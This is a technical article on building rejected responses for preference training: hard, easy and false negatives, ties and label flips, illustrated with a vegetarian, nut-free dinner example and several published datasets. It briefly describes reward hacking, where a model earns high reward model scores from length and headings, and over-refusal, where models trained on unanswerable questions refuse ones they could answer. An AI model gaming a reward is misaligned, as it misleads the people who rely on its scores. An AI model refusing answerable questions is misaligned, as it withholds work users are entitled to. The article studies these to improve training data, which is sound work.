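# Building hard negative pairs for preference training, and avoiding rejected responses that are still valid

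## Preference pairs, hard negatives and valid responses marked as rejected

Preference training comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text and, from worked examples, to answer requests. It teaches the model which of two answers to the same request is better. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a context, a chosen response and a rejected response. The context is everything the response must fit: the system prompt, any documents, the earlier turns of the conversation, the facts the user has stated, and the request itself.

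Some developers use such pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that scores each response, and then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards responses that score well. Others skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

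The labels in a preference dataset are judgments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Much current data involves no human annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took their chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter language model and their rejected responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family. The label in such a pair depends on which model wrote the response, so a good answer from the small model enters the dataset as rejected unless a later check removes it.

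### The dinner example

A user writes that she is vegetarian, that her daughter is allergic to nuts, and that she needs dinner in half an hour. The chosen response is a chickpea curry: "Fry an onion with curry powder, add a tin of chickpeas and a tin of tomatoes, simmer for fifteen minutes and serve with rice." This is also the gold answer, the known good answer that the dataset builder started from. Other good answers may exist. There are four candidates for the rejected response:

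1. Chicken curry: the same recipe with diced chicken in place of the tin of chickpeas.
2. Cashew curry: the same chickpea recipe, word for word, with "and a handful of cashews" added at the end.
3. Lentil soup: "Boil red lentils in vegetable stock with a chopped carrot for twenty minutes, blend until smooth and serve with toast."
4. Router instructions: "Unplug the router, wait thirty seconds and plug it back in."

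The soup suits a vegetarian, contains no nuts and takes less than half an hour. Nothing is wrong with it.

### What the training formulas do with a pair

Both training methods rest on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

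Here $x$ is the context, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected response, and $r(x,y)$ the score of response $y$ in context $x$. $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the probability unchanged.

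A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the reward model's adjustable parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its pairs, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores the chickpea curry 2 points above the chicken curry, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chicken curry scores 1 point higher, the loss rises to 1.31. Widening the margin in favor of the chickpea curry always lowers the loss, but no finite margin brings it to zero.

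DPO reaches a similar loss without a separate scorer. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on preferences, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to the starting model. For the model that best meets this aim, the reward and the model's own probabilities stand in a fixed relation:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \Delta(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

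In this relation $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to response $y$ in context $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, the frozen copy of the starting model. The difference of their logarithms, $\Delta(x,y)$, is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the response, and it is negative where training has lowered it. The constant $\beta$, a positive number, sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. The normalising term $Z(x)$ is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the context, so it cancels when one subtracts one response's reward from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

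$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_c) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the language model in training, $\Delta_\theta$ is $\Delta$ worked out with that model's current probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is again the average over the pairs in the dataset. At the first step that model and the reference are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Take $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose training raises the log-probability of the chickpea curry by 5 and lowers that of the chicken curry by 5. The margin becomes 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31.

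Neither loss has a term for why a response was rejected. A person reading the chicken pair sees at once that the recipe breaks the user's diet, but the formula includes only the two texts and which one was preferred. The model has to learn the reason from the differences between the texts.

### Hard, easy and false negatives

A hard negative is a rejected response that resembles a good answer but is wrong for this context. An easy negative is one that a reader can identify without considering the context, such as an off-topic reply. A false negative is a response labelled as rejected that is acceptable in its context. These terms come from information retrieval, where a negative is a passage that does not answer the query. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) surveys that field. Dialogue researchers applied the terms to responses,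 and *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues* (Penha and Hauff, 2022) defines false negatives as responses "potentially valid for the context".

| Rejected candidate | Kind | Difference from the chickpea curry | What the pair can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken curry | Hard negative | Chicken for chickpeas | To respect the user's diet |
| Cashew curry | Hard negative | Five added words | To apply the daughter's allergy to the recipe |
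| Lentil soup | False negative | Dish, ingredients and method | To prefer curry to soup, or some other accident of the pair |
| Router instructions | Easy negative | Topic | To stay on topic |

The chicken curry is a useful rejected response because it would be a good answer for somebody who eats meat. A model could fit this pair by learning that chicken is bad in general, and only other pairs, in which the chicken curry is the chosen response for a meat-eater, rule that out. The cashew curry is the most dangerous of the four and also the most instructive, because it differs from the chosen response only in the nuts. The router instructions teach the model something it can already do, so their margin soon grows large and the pair then has almost no effect on training.

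Researchers disagree about how much the rejected responses matter. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) held the chosen responses fixed, varied the quality of the rejected ones, and saw little change in the trained model's performance. Better chosen responses helped consistently. However, their experiments varied general quality, whereas a cashew curry is a high-quality recipe with one fault that is apparent only from this user's message.

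Searching for hard negatives also brings in false negatives, because a wrong answer is more convincing the more features it shares with right answers. Penha and Hauff checked by hand 90 supposed negatives from each of three selection methods. They found no valid responses among the random picks, 6 among those from a keyword search, and 30 among those from a neural search model. The sample covered only nine dialogues, so the exact shares mean little, but the direction agrees with evidence from passage retrieval. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate from *RocketQA* (2020), a method for training passage retrievers, that 70% of the top-ranked passages without a label were relevant.

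### False negatives, ties and label flips

The terms "false negative", "tie" and "label flip" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A false negative is a single response that is acceptable but marked as rejected, like the lentil soup, regardless of which response it is paired with. A tie is a pair whose two responses are equally acceptable. A label flip is a pair whose labels are reversed, as when somebody marks the worse response, the cashew curry, as chosen and the plain curry as rejected.

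These cases differ in the margin that an ideal model would have on each pair. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that a careful judge who knows the context prefers the response labelled as chosen. Setting $\sigma(\text{margin}) = \gamma$ gives an ideal margin of $\log\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$. For chickpea curry over chicken curry, $\gamma$ might be 0.99, which gives an ideal margin of 4.6. If the judge has no reason to choose between the curry and the soup, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the ideal margin is 0. If she finds the curry slightly more filling, $\gamma$ might be 0.6 and the ideal margin 0.4. The labels on that last pair are in the right order, but the soup is still a false negative because training will treat a good dinner as something to avoid. For the flipped cashew pair, $\gamma$ is 0.01 and the ideal margin is −4.6.

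Swapping the labels fixes a flip, but it doesn't fix the curry and soup pair, because the curry then becomes the false negative. That pair has to be removed, or the soup has to move to another pair as a chosen response.

Standard losses do not account for ties. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out that Bradley-Terry assigns probability only to one side winning, and that the ideal margin on a tied pair is close to zero. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a work on video generation, reports that reward models trained with this loss tend to give tied pairs sizeable margins, as if one side had clearly won. According to Chen and colleagues, the common practice is to discard ties before training. The developers of Llama 3, for instance, kept only pairs that raters had marked as better or significantly better. That works when somebody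 has compared the two responses and could have called them similar. A pipeline that labels the gold answer as chosen and whatever the search returned as rejected does not include this comparison, so it cannot filter out ties.

Such a pipeline also produces one-sided noise, which is label error that always runs in the same direction. By contrast, if annotators choose between curry and soup by coin toss, each dish is chosen about as often as it is rejected over many pairs, and the errors roughly cancel. Pan and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, a model fully trained with DPO raises or lowers the probability of each response according to how often it was chosen relative to how often it was rejected. A ratio of one leaves the probability where it was in the reference model. When valid alternatives to the gold answer appear only as rejected responses, the ratio is below one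 for all of them, and adding more data of the same kind does not correct it.

Pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses are identical do less harm, because the two halves of the DPO loss cancel exactly and the model learns nothing from them. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) found such pairs in a public set of 3,000 preference pairs for reasoning tasks. Removing repeated queries and pairs with the same final answer on both sides left 1,659 pairs.

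### Why similarity of wording misleads

In the dinner example, the harmful response looks more like the chosen response than the valid alternative does. The harmful cashew curry keeps all 24 words of the chosen response and adds five. The valid soup has 20 words, and only seven of them, such as "with" and "minutes", also occur in the chosen response.

Most automatic filters compare texts by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The list can be treated as an arrow, and texts with related meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows by multiplying their matching numbers, adding up the products and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths, $\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1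 for opposite directions. In an invented example with two dimensions, the chickpea curry is (4, 3), the cashew curry (4, 2), the soup (1, 3) and the router instructions (3, −4). The chickpea curry has length 5 and the cashew curry length 4.47, so their similarity is (16 + 6) / (5 × 4.47) = 0.98. The same calculation gives the chickpea curry a similarity of 0.82 with the soup and 0 with the router instructions.

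A similarity threshold is a cut-off on this number. *SkillRouter* (2026), a system that finds suitable skills for AI agents, drops a negative as probably false if its similarity to a correct item exceeds 0.92. With the invented vectors, that rule would drop the cashew curry, the best hard negative in the set, and keep the valid soup as a rejected response. Keeping only the candidates above 0.92 would remove the soup, but it would also let through a reworded chickpea curry, which is valid, as a rejected response. Both rules fail because similarity to one good answer doesn't show whether a dinner is safe for this family.

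### The order of work

Building a dataset of this kind takes five steps, and the order matters.

1. Make candidates: write or sample several wrong responses for each context, since many will drop out later.
2. Choose among them for difficulty. The cut can be severe: *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) began with about 600,000 sampled solutions to mathematics problems and ended with about 10,000 pairs.
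3. Audit: read a random sample of the chosen rejections against their full contexts and count the valid ones. The count shows whether screening is worth its cost, and the sample supplies labelled cases on which to test a screen.
4. Screen the whole set with whichever automatic check did well on the audit sample. Where a task has one correct result this can be simple. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* drew 5,000 new problems, had a small model answer them, discarded every answer that matched the known solution, and kept 2,475 pairs. No such answer key exists for dinner.
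5. Train, with a loss that suits the kind of label error still in the data.

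## Writing rejected responses that conflict with the context

The first of the five steps is to make the candidates. A dataset builder can use an answer that is right for someone else, corrupt the gold answer, change the context while keeping the answer, or take a response from another conversation. Any of these methods can produce a response that conflicts with the context, like the chicken curry or the cashew curry, but each will occasionally produce a valid one, like the lentil soup. These valid responses arise differently in each method, so a check that suits one method can miss the false negatives of another.

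### Answers that are true in the world but wrong in the passage

Language models often answer from memory even when the user has supplied a document with different facts. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built preference pairs to correct this, in four steps:

1. They collected facts from Wikidata, a public database, in the form (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom). They kept to subjects with much-visited Wikipedia pages, so that a model would probably know the true answers.
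2. For some questions they used a single fact. For others they linked two to four facts into a chain. They then replaced one fact, or every fact in the chain, with a false one of the same kind.
3. GPT-4 wrote a passage around the true facts, and the researchers swapped the names in it afterwards, including aliases and other forms of each name. A model asked to write the false passage directly might have ignored the false fact or contradicted it.
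4. They turned each chain into a response by filling in sentence templates. The chosen response follows the altered facts, and the rejected response follows the real ones.

In one of their examples, the altered passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. The chosen response reasons that the answer is Komšić, and the rejected response reasons that it is Charles III. Both responses come from the same templates, so they have the same layout and nearly the same length, and they differ in little besides the names.

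On questions that depend on one altered fact, the share of responses that followed the passage rose from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B and from 61.5% to 92.3% for Llama2-7B. Both models are several generations old, so the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more useful today than the percentages themselves. When Bi and colleagues trained the same models on the chosen responses alone, the share rose by at most 1.7 percentage points. This is in tension with the finding of Pan and colleagues that rejected responses matter little. The comparison changes the training method as well as the data, so it can't isolate the effect of the rejected responses, but it suggests that a rejected response matters more when it contains exactly the mistake the model was already making. The advantage was smaller on chains in which every fact was false, where Llama2-7B reached 52.7% and a carefully worded prompt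 without any training reached 50.7%.

A weakness of this design is that the rejected answer is true in every pair, so a model could lower its loss by learning to avoid facts from its earlier training, without following the passage any more closely. Bi and colleagues tested the trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and report no loss of ability. Adding pairs in which the passage agrees with the real world and the true answer is the chosen one can also guard against the problem.

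False negatives arise here in two ways. The first is a swap that doesn't change the answer. If the altered passage had made Moore Canadian and left the rest of the chain alone, Charles III would still have been correct, because he is also Canada's head of state. A program can catch this by comparing the final answers of the two chains.

The second is harder to catch. A user who pastes in a passage with the wrong president may well want to know about the error. If the request begins "according to the passage", the answer "Charles III" is wrong because it contradicts the passage. Without those words, it is wrong only under a convention that the dataset builder adopted and the user doesn't know about. Writing the convention into the context fixes this, for instance with a system prompt that gives the supplied documents priority over general knowledge.

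### Taking the evidence out of the passage

A builder can avoid false passages by removing the evidence for a fact instead of changing the fact. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with two passages, one with the evidence and one without it. A model should answer when the evidence is present and reply "I don't know" when it is missing.

In their example, the question asks what year Massachusetts first required children to attend school. The original passage mentions the beginnings of compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852", and the edited passage omits only those four words. The answer 1852 is still true, but the edited passage no longer supports it.

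For questions that depend on a single passage, the researchers instructed a language model to go through the passage sentence by sentence and remove or replace any sentence that contained the answer, leaving the others unchanged. For questions that need several passages, they used existing annotations to identify the relevant passages and replaced one of them with an irrelevant passage.

Two postgraduate students then read the model's rewrites and kept only those in which the evidence was gone. They kept 762 of 1,000 ordinary passages and 791 of 1,000 counterfactual ones, so between 21% and 24% of the edits failed. Zhang and colleagues present the success rates as high and as evidence that the pipeline works, but the failures are a problem for building preference pairs. After a failed edit, the passage still supports the "unsupported" answer, and marking that answer as rejected would create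 a false negative. One likely cause is that the instructions target sentences that mention the answer, while a passage can also give it indirectly, as in "three years after the law of 1849".

The students checked only the evaluation data, and nobody manually checked the 1,997 single-passage training examples from the same pipeline. At the same failure rate, about 475 of the supposedly unanswerable questions in those examples would still have an answer in the passage.

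Zhang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of training on preference pairs. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and favours those with higher rewards. They list several other recent methods for context faithfulness that also use reinforcement learning, including FaithRL and KnowRL. Zhang and colleagues' data would be easy to convert to preference pairs. With the original passage, 1852 is the chosen response and "I don't know" is the rejected one, and with the edited passage the two are swapped.

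The dataset needs both original and edited passages. If it contains only edited ones, "I don't know" is always the preferred response, and a model can satisfy every pair by refusing every question. Zhang and colleagues varied the proportions and found that a larger share of unanswerable examples reduced unsupported answers but also made models refuse questions they could have answered.

The two passages should also belong to the same question. In another experiment, the researchers took the answerable examples from one collection of questions and the unanswerable ones from another. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages of test questions.

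| Training data | Several passages: answers without evidence | Several passages: refuses despite evidence | One passage: answers without evidence | One passage: refuses despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Answerable questions need several passages, unanswerable ones need one | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Answerable questions need one passage, unanswerable ones need several | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
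| Both versions of every question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

When answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources, the model in effect learned to tell the sources apart, answering whatever resembled the first and refusing whatever resembled the second. Preference data can have the same problem. If all the conversations about allergies come from one template and all those without dietary restrictions come from another, a model can learn to respond cautiously to the first template without learning to check for nuts.

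### Damaging the gold answer

Another approach is to insert a mistake into the gold answer, as in the cashew curry example. This works best when the answer has parts that a program can count, and the most detailed published rules come from a task of that kind.

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, give a model two accounts of the same event or topic, such as two news reports. In three separate tasks, the model copies out the clauses that agree, the clauses that contradict each other, and the clauses with no counterpart in the other account. The gold answer is a list that a group of language models compiled and voted on.

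To get rejected responses, they first ran a weak model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the same task and compared its list with the gold list. They sorted its mistakes into three types. An omission leaves out a correct item, a false positive adds a wrong one, and a replacement exchanges a correct item for a wrong one. They discarded lists that were correct or empty, as well as lists that differed greatly in length from the gold list. For omissions and false positives the difference in the number of items could not exceed

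$$\Delta_{\max} = \max\big(1, \text{round}(0.25\,|G|)\big)$$

where $|G|$ is the number of items in the gold list. The average gold list has about eight agreeing pairs of clauses, which allows a difference of two. It has only about two contradicting pairs, which allows a difference of one.

When the weak model had produced nothing suitable, Hossain and Karmaker corrupted the gold list directly, using wrong items drawn only from the same two accounts. For example, a gold list of contradictions might include two clauses on household costs, one predicting a fall and the other a possible rise. A rejected list could replace them with two clauses reporting, in different words, that the Senate passed a bill with support from both parties. Both replacement clauses appear in the accounts and are related, but they agree with each other.

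They also set target proportions for the types of mistake. Replacements made up 45% to 55% of the target for each task, because replacing an item keeps the list the same length, so a model can't pick the right response by counting. If the assigned type of mistake was impossible for an example, they made a replacement instead. If they could not make any valid rejected response, they dropped the example. Few builders write down that last rule, but it is worth copying because a pipeline that must produce a rejected response for every context will produce some that are acceptable.

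DPO still performed poorly. Hossain and Karmaker scored each list with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that are listed. On contradictions, three of the four models scored lower after DPO than with prompting alone. Qwen-3-8B fell from 22.7 to 18.6, whereas it reached 50.8 with ordinary fine-tuning on the gold lists and 39.5 with GRPO. On agreeing clauses, DPO raised scores by 6 to 14 points, far less than fine-tuning did.

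Hossain and Karmaker suggest that two long lists with one differing item give DPO only a weak signal about where the mistake is. There are at least two other possible reasons. First, they ran DPO at one-fortieth of the learning rate used for fine-tuning, which may have been too low. Second, the gold lists were least reliable for contradictions. An annotator who listed all the contradictions in 100 pairs of accounts found 182, but the gold lists contained only 168 of them. If the weak model finds one of the other 14, the comparison with the gold list counts it as a false positive, and the response is rejected for a correct item. The experiments do not show which of these explanations is right.

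The third one matters most for a builder, because comparing a response with a gold answer works only if the gold answer is complete. With enough reading, a builder can complete a list of contradictions, but not a list of suitable vegetarian dinners, so the dinner example has to start from a constraint that the edit will break.

### When the inserted error is too slight

In *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*, Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to insert the mistakes when building preference data for MediPhi, a 3.8-billion-parameter model for clinical text. They gave GPT-4o an instruction, its input, a good output and one error type drawn at random from a list of twelve, and asked for an output that was "marginally worse" but "still seems reasonable at first glance". This produced 130,852 preference pairs.

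Fine-tuning on good outputs raised MediPhi's average score on twelve clinical datasets from 39.3 to 43.0, and DPO on the new pairs then raised it only slightly, to 43.4. When the researchers gave the same two rounds of training to Phi-3.5 mini, the original model without MediPhi's earlier medical training, DPO left its average at 42.2.

The list of error types may be part of the reason. Some, such as factual inaccuracy, logical flaws and misinterpretation, make a clinical answer wrong. Six others are milder: over-verbosity, brevity, unbalanced detail, stylistic issues, grammatical errors and spelling errors. A discharge summary with a misspelt word is worse than one without, but a doctor can still use it. If each type came up equally often, about 65,000 of the rejected outputs would have one of these milder faults. Corbeil and colleagues do not report how many were still usable, or how the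 gain differed by type.

In the previous section's terms, such a pair has its labels in the right order, but its rejected response is a false negative. How much that matters depends on the builder's purpose and the task. The pair is usable as it is for teaching tidier prose, but if the builder wants the model to respect the context, it trains the model on spelling instead and teaches it to avoid an answer that fit. Spelling matters more in some tasks than in others. Some of MediPhi's training tasks require output in JSON, a format that other programs read, where one wrong letter in a field name can make the whole output useless.

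The size of an edit doesn't determine whether the rejected response conflicts with the context. If a user wants dinner within half an hour and the gold recipe simmers a chickpea curry for fifteen minutes, a one-word change from "fifteen" to "fifty" breaks the limit and makes a good hard negative. Changing the word to "twenty" instead makes a false negative, because dinner is still ready on time.

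The builder can name the constraint before making the edit, then ask the model to break that constraint and change nothing else. "Write a version that takes longer than half an hour" is a better instruction than "write a slightly worse version", because a slightly worse recipe may still be one the user would happily cook. Afterwards, somebody who has not seen the gold answer should read the edited response with its context and decide whether the user could act on it, because any difference looks like a fault when the two responses are compared.

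### Changing the context so that the preference reverses

With most of the methods so far, a model can still learn that chicken is bad in general. A builder can prevent this by using the same two responses in two pairs, with a different context in each, so that the response chosen in one pair is rejected in the other.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a dataset on this principle. Their starting point was that annotators comparing two responses agree only about 65% of the time, often because the request leaves out something they need to know. They generated the data with a series of prompts to GPT-4 Turbo. Each unit has one request, two responses and two added contexts, and the better response changes with the context.

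One request in the dataset asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers nutrition and the history of Hawaiian pizza, which suits a context where a student needs the essay for a nutrition class. The second covers sales and supply chains, which suits a context where a student is preparing for a business competition. The dataset has 10,167 such paired samples for training and 1,000 for testing. One version gives the context as a one-sentence criterion, and the other gives it as a longer scenario.

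A short calculation shows why the reversal works. Suppose a reward model ignores the added context and always scores the nutrition essay $m$ points above the business essay. In the first context its margin is $m$ and in the second it is $-m$. Its average loss over the two pairs is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(2 + e^{m} + e^{-m}\big)$$

This loss is lowest at $m = 0$, where it equals 0.69, the same as for a model that has learned nothing. A fixed preference of 2 points in either direction raises it to 1.13. The loss falls below 0.69 only if the scores change with the context.

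Without the added context, every model Pitis and colleagues tested chose correctly about half the time. A 7-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly in 86.7% of cases when given the criterion and in 74.9% when given the scenario. After training on the reversal pairs mixed with an existing preference dataset, it reached 98.5% and 96.2%. The improvement partly carried over to other data. On a set that other researchers had built from varied system prompts, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7%. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, a GPT-4 model guessed the missing context, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.1%.

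Another test shows that reward models can largely ignore context before they are trained on the reversal pairs. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction asking for bad examples and higher ratings for poor responses. A model that followed it would almost never have picked the ordinarily preferred response. On the Chatbot Arena conversations, the reward model picked that response 64.8% of the time before training on the reversal pairs and 51.8% after. On a second dataset, the share fell from 50.5% to 29.3%.

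The dataset did well on false negatives. People who judged 100 samples of each version without seeing the labels agreed with 97% of the criterion labels and 95% of the scenario labels. Pitis and colleagues had designed the prompts so that people would agree on the better response, and accepted that the choices would be rather easy once the context was known. However, the human check establishes only which response is better, not whether the other would have been acceptable. A business essay is a poor fit for a nutrition class, but a slightly informal answer may still be acceptable when the criterion is a formal tone.

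To reverse a preference, the second context has to add a constraint that rules out the first answer, because removing a constraint just makes more responses acceptable. Deleting "I am vegetarian" from the dinner example produces a tie, since people who eat meat can also eat chickpeas, and labelling the chickpea curry as rejected would make it a false negative. If the user instead eats meat and asks for a way to use up the chicken in her fridge, the chicken curry is right and the chickpea curry fails.

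In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) let annotators compare responses to different requests. An annotator sees two requests, each with its response, and chooses the better combination. The standard DPO loss does not cover this case, because the hard-to-compute term $Z(x)$ cancels only when both responses have the same context. With two contexts $x_1$ and $x_2$, a difference of $\beta\log Z(x_1) - \beta\log Z(x_2)$ remains. Their method, joint preference optimisation, raises the joint probability of the preferred request and response relative to that of the other combination. They report win rates 5.2% higher than DPO's on summarisation and 3.3% higher on open-ended dialogue.

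Such comparisons need care as a source of hard negatives, because "rejected" means only that the annotator preferred an answer to a different request. If she prefers the chickpea curry for the vegetarian to correct router instructions for somebody with a broken connection, the instructions are rejected even though nothing is wrong with them. A builder who later reuses these responses as ordinary rejected responses to their own requests will add false negatives to the data.

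### Borrowing responses from other conversations

The easiest way to get a rejected response is to take an answer from another conversation. Dialogue researchers did this long before they trained language models on preferences. In response selection, a model has to pick the next reply in a conversation from a list of candidates. Researchers used the reply a person actually gave as the correct candidate and replies from other conversations as the wrong ones, so nobody had to label the data.

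Random sampling assumes that a reply written for one conversation is wrong in another. This is nearly always true for long and specific answers, but "Thanks, I'll try that" fits thousands of conversations. Penha and Hauff found no valid replies among their 90 random picks, but a true share of 3% could have gone unseen even if the picks had been independent, which is doubtful with nine dialogues. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, a 3% share would mean 3,000 valid responses marked as rejected.

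Searching for answers to similar requests gives harder rejected responses than borrowing answers at random, but it returns lentil soups along with the dinners that contain meat or nuts. Checking each dish against the user's stated facts can separate the two kinds, but the search score can't, because it measures how well a dish matches the request for dinner and both kinds match.

Easy rejected responses are still useful. *RRM* (2024), a method for training reward models, uses responses to other prompts as rejected responses to counter reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores through features unrelated to quality. Suppose a reward model has come to favour long answers with many headings. Training it to prefer the short chickpea recipe to a long answer about routers with many headings teaches it to rely less on length and headings and more on relevance to the request. The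 pair doesn't teach it to account for the nut allergy, since it can pick the right response by topic alone.

If every rejected response is borrowed from one archive and every chosen response comes from a single model, the archive's style identifies the rejected response, much as the source of a question did in the experiment with mismatched passages. Borrowing both responses from the same pool avoids this. So does using each answer as the chosen response in its own conversation and as the rejected response in another, so that no style appears only in rejected responses.

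### The methods compared

The table compares the methods. The percentages come from the human checks described above and, for responses found by search, from Penha and Hauff. The other entries are judgments.

| Method | Difficulty of the rejected response | Cost | Risk that the rejected response is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer against an altered passage | High if the model already knows the fact | Low, given a database of facts | Low if the two chains end in different answers and the context gives the passage priority |
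| Answer whose evidence has gone from the passage | High | One rewrite per passage and a human check | 21% to 24% of rewrites before checking |
| Gold list with items missing, added or replaced | High, within a limit on size | Low once a gold list exists | Low if the gold list is complete, higher if it is not |
| "Marginally worse" rewrite of the gold answer | High, though the fault may be trivial | One call to a strong model per pair | High for faults of style, length or spelling |
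| Rewrite that breaks a named constraint | High | One call to a strong model and a check of the constraint | Low |
| Same two responses in two contexts | High, since only the context decides | Several calls to a strong model per unit | Human raters disputed 3% to 5% of labels; more if the second context only removes a constraint |
| Comparison across different requests | Varies | One judgment per comparison | High if the losing response is reused for its own request |
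| Random response from another conversation | Low | Almost nothing | None in 90, but higher for generic replies |
| Similar response found by search | Medium to high | One search per context | 7% with keywords, 33% with a neural model |

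## Deciding how close the rejected response should be to the chosen one

Once several candidates have been written for each context, the builder has to pick one for the dataset. The usual advice is to pick the hardest, meaning the wrong answer that most resembles a right one. Experiments on this advice have had conflicting results, partly because researchers measure resemblance differently. Some compare wording, some use the probability a model assigns to each response, and others use a quality score. These measures can rank the same candidates in opposite orders. For instance, the cashew curry is close to the chickpea curry in wording but not in quality, while the lentil soup is close to it in quality but not in wording.

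### Why a harder pair might teach more

When DPO takes a training step on one pair, it changes the model's parameters in proportion to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_c\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big)$$

where $m$ is the pair's margin and $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of response $y$ fastest. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ works as a weight. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. This is why an easy pair soon stops contributing, while a pair that the model still confuses keeps its weight.

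At the first step, however, every margin is 0 and all four dinner pairs have the same weight, so they differ only in the bracket. For the chickpea and cashew curries, the two directions are nearly the same and mostly cancel, which leaves a small update about nuts. For the router instructions, little cancels, and the update is large but mostly about the topic. A hard pair therefore gives narrower updates that continue for longer, which helps if the remaining difference is what the model needs to learn.

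### Sampling rejected responses during training

Monte-Carlo preference optimisation (MC-PO) keeps a fixed set of candidates for each prompt and reselects the rejected response from that set as the model changes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derive it by treating preference training as fitting a probability model over all possible responses. The model's normalising constant is a sum over all these responses, which cannot be computed. A sample of responses can approximate the sum, and it works best when it favours the responses that contribute most. When only one response is sampled, the resulting loss is exactly the DPO loss, and the sampled response is the rejected one.

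MC-PO picks candidate $i$ with probability

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta\Delta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\Delta(x,y_j)}}$$

where $\Delta$ is, as before, the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response. (The published algorithm also includes the chosen response in the sum, which the example here leaves out.) At the start every $\Delta$ is 0, so each of the four dinner candidates has a 25% chance. Suppose that with $\beta = 0.1$ training then raises the log-probability of the chicken curry by 10 and those of the cashew curry and the soup by 20 each, and lowers that of the router instructions by 30. The chances become 15%, 42%, 42% and 0.3%.

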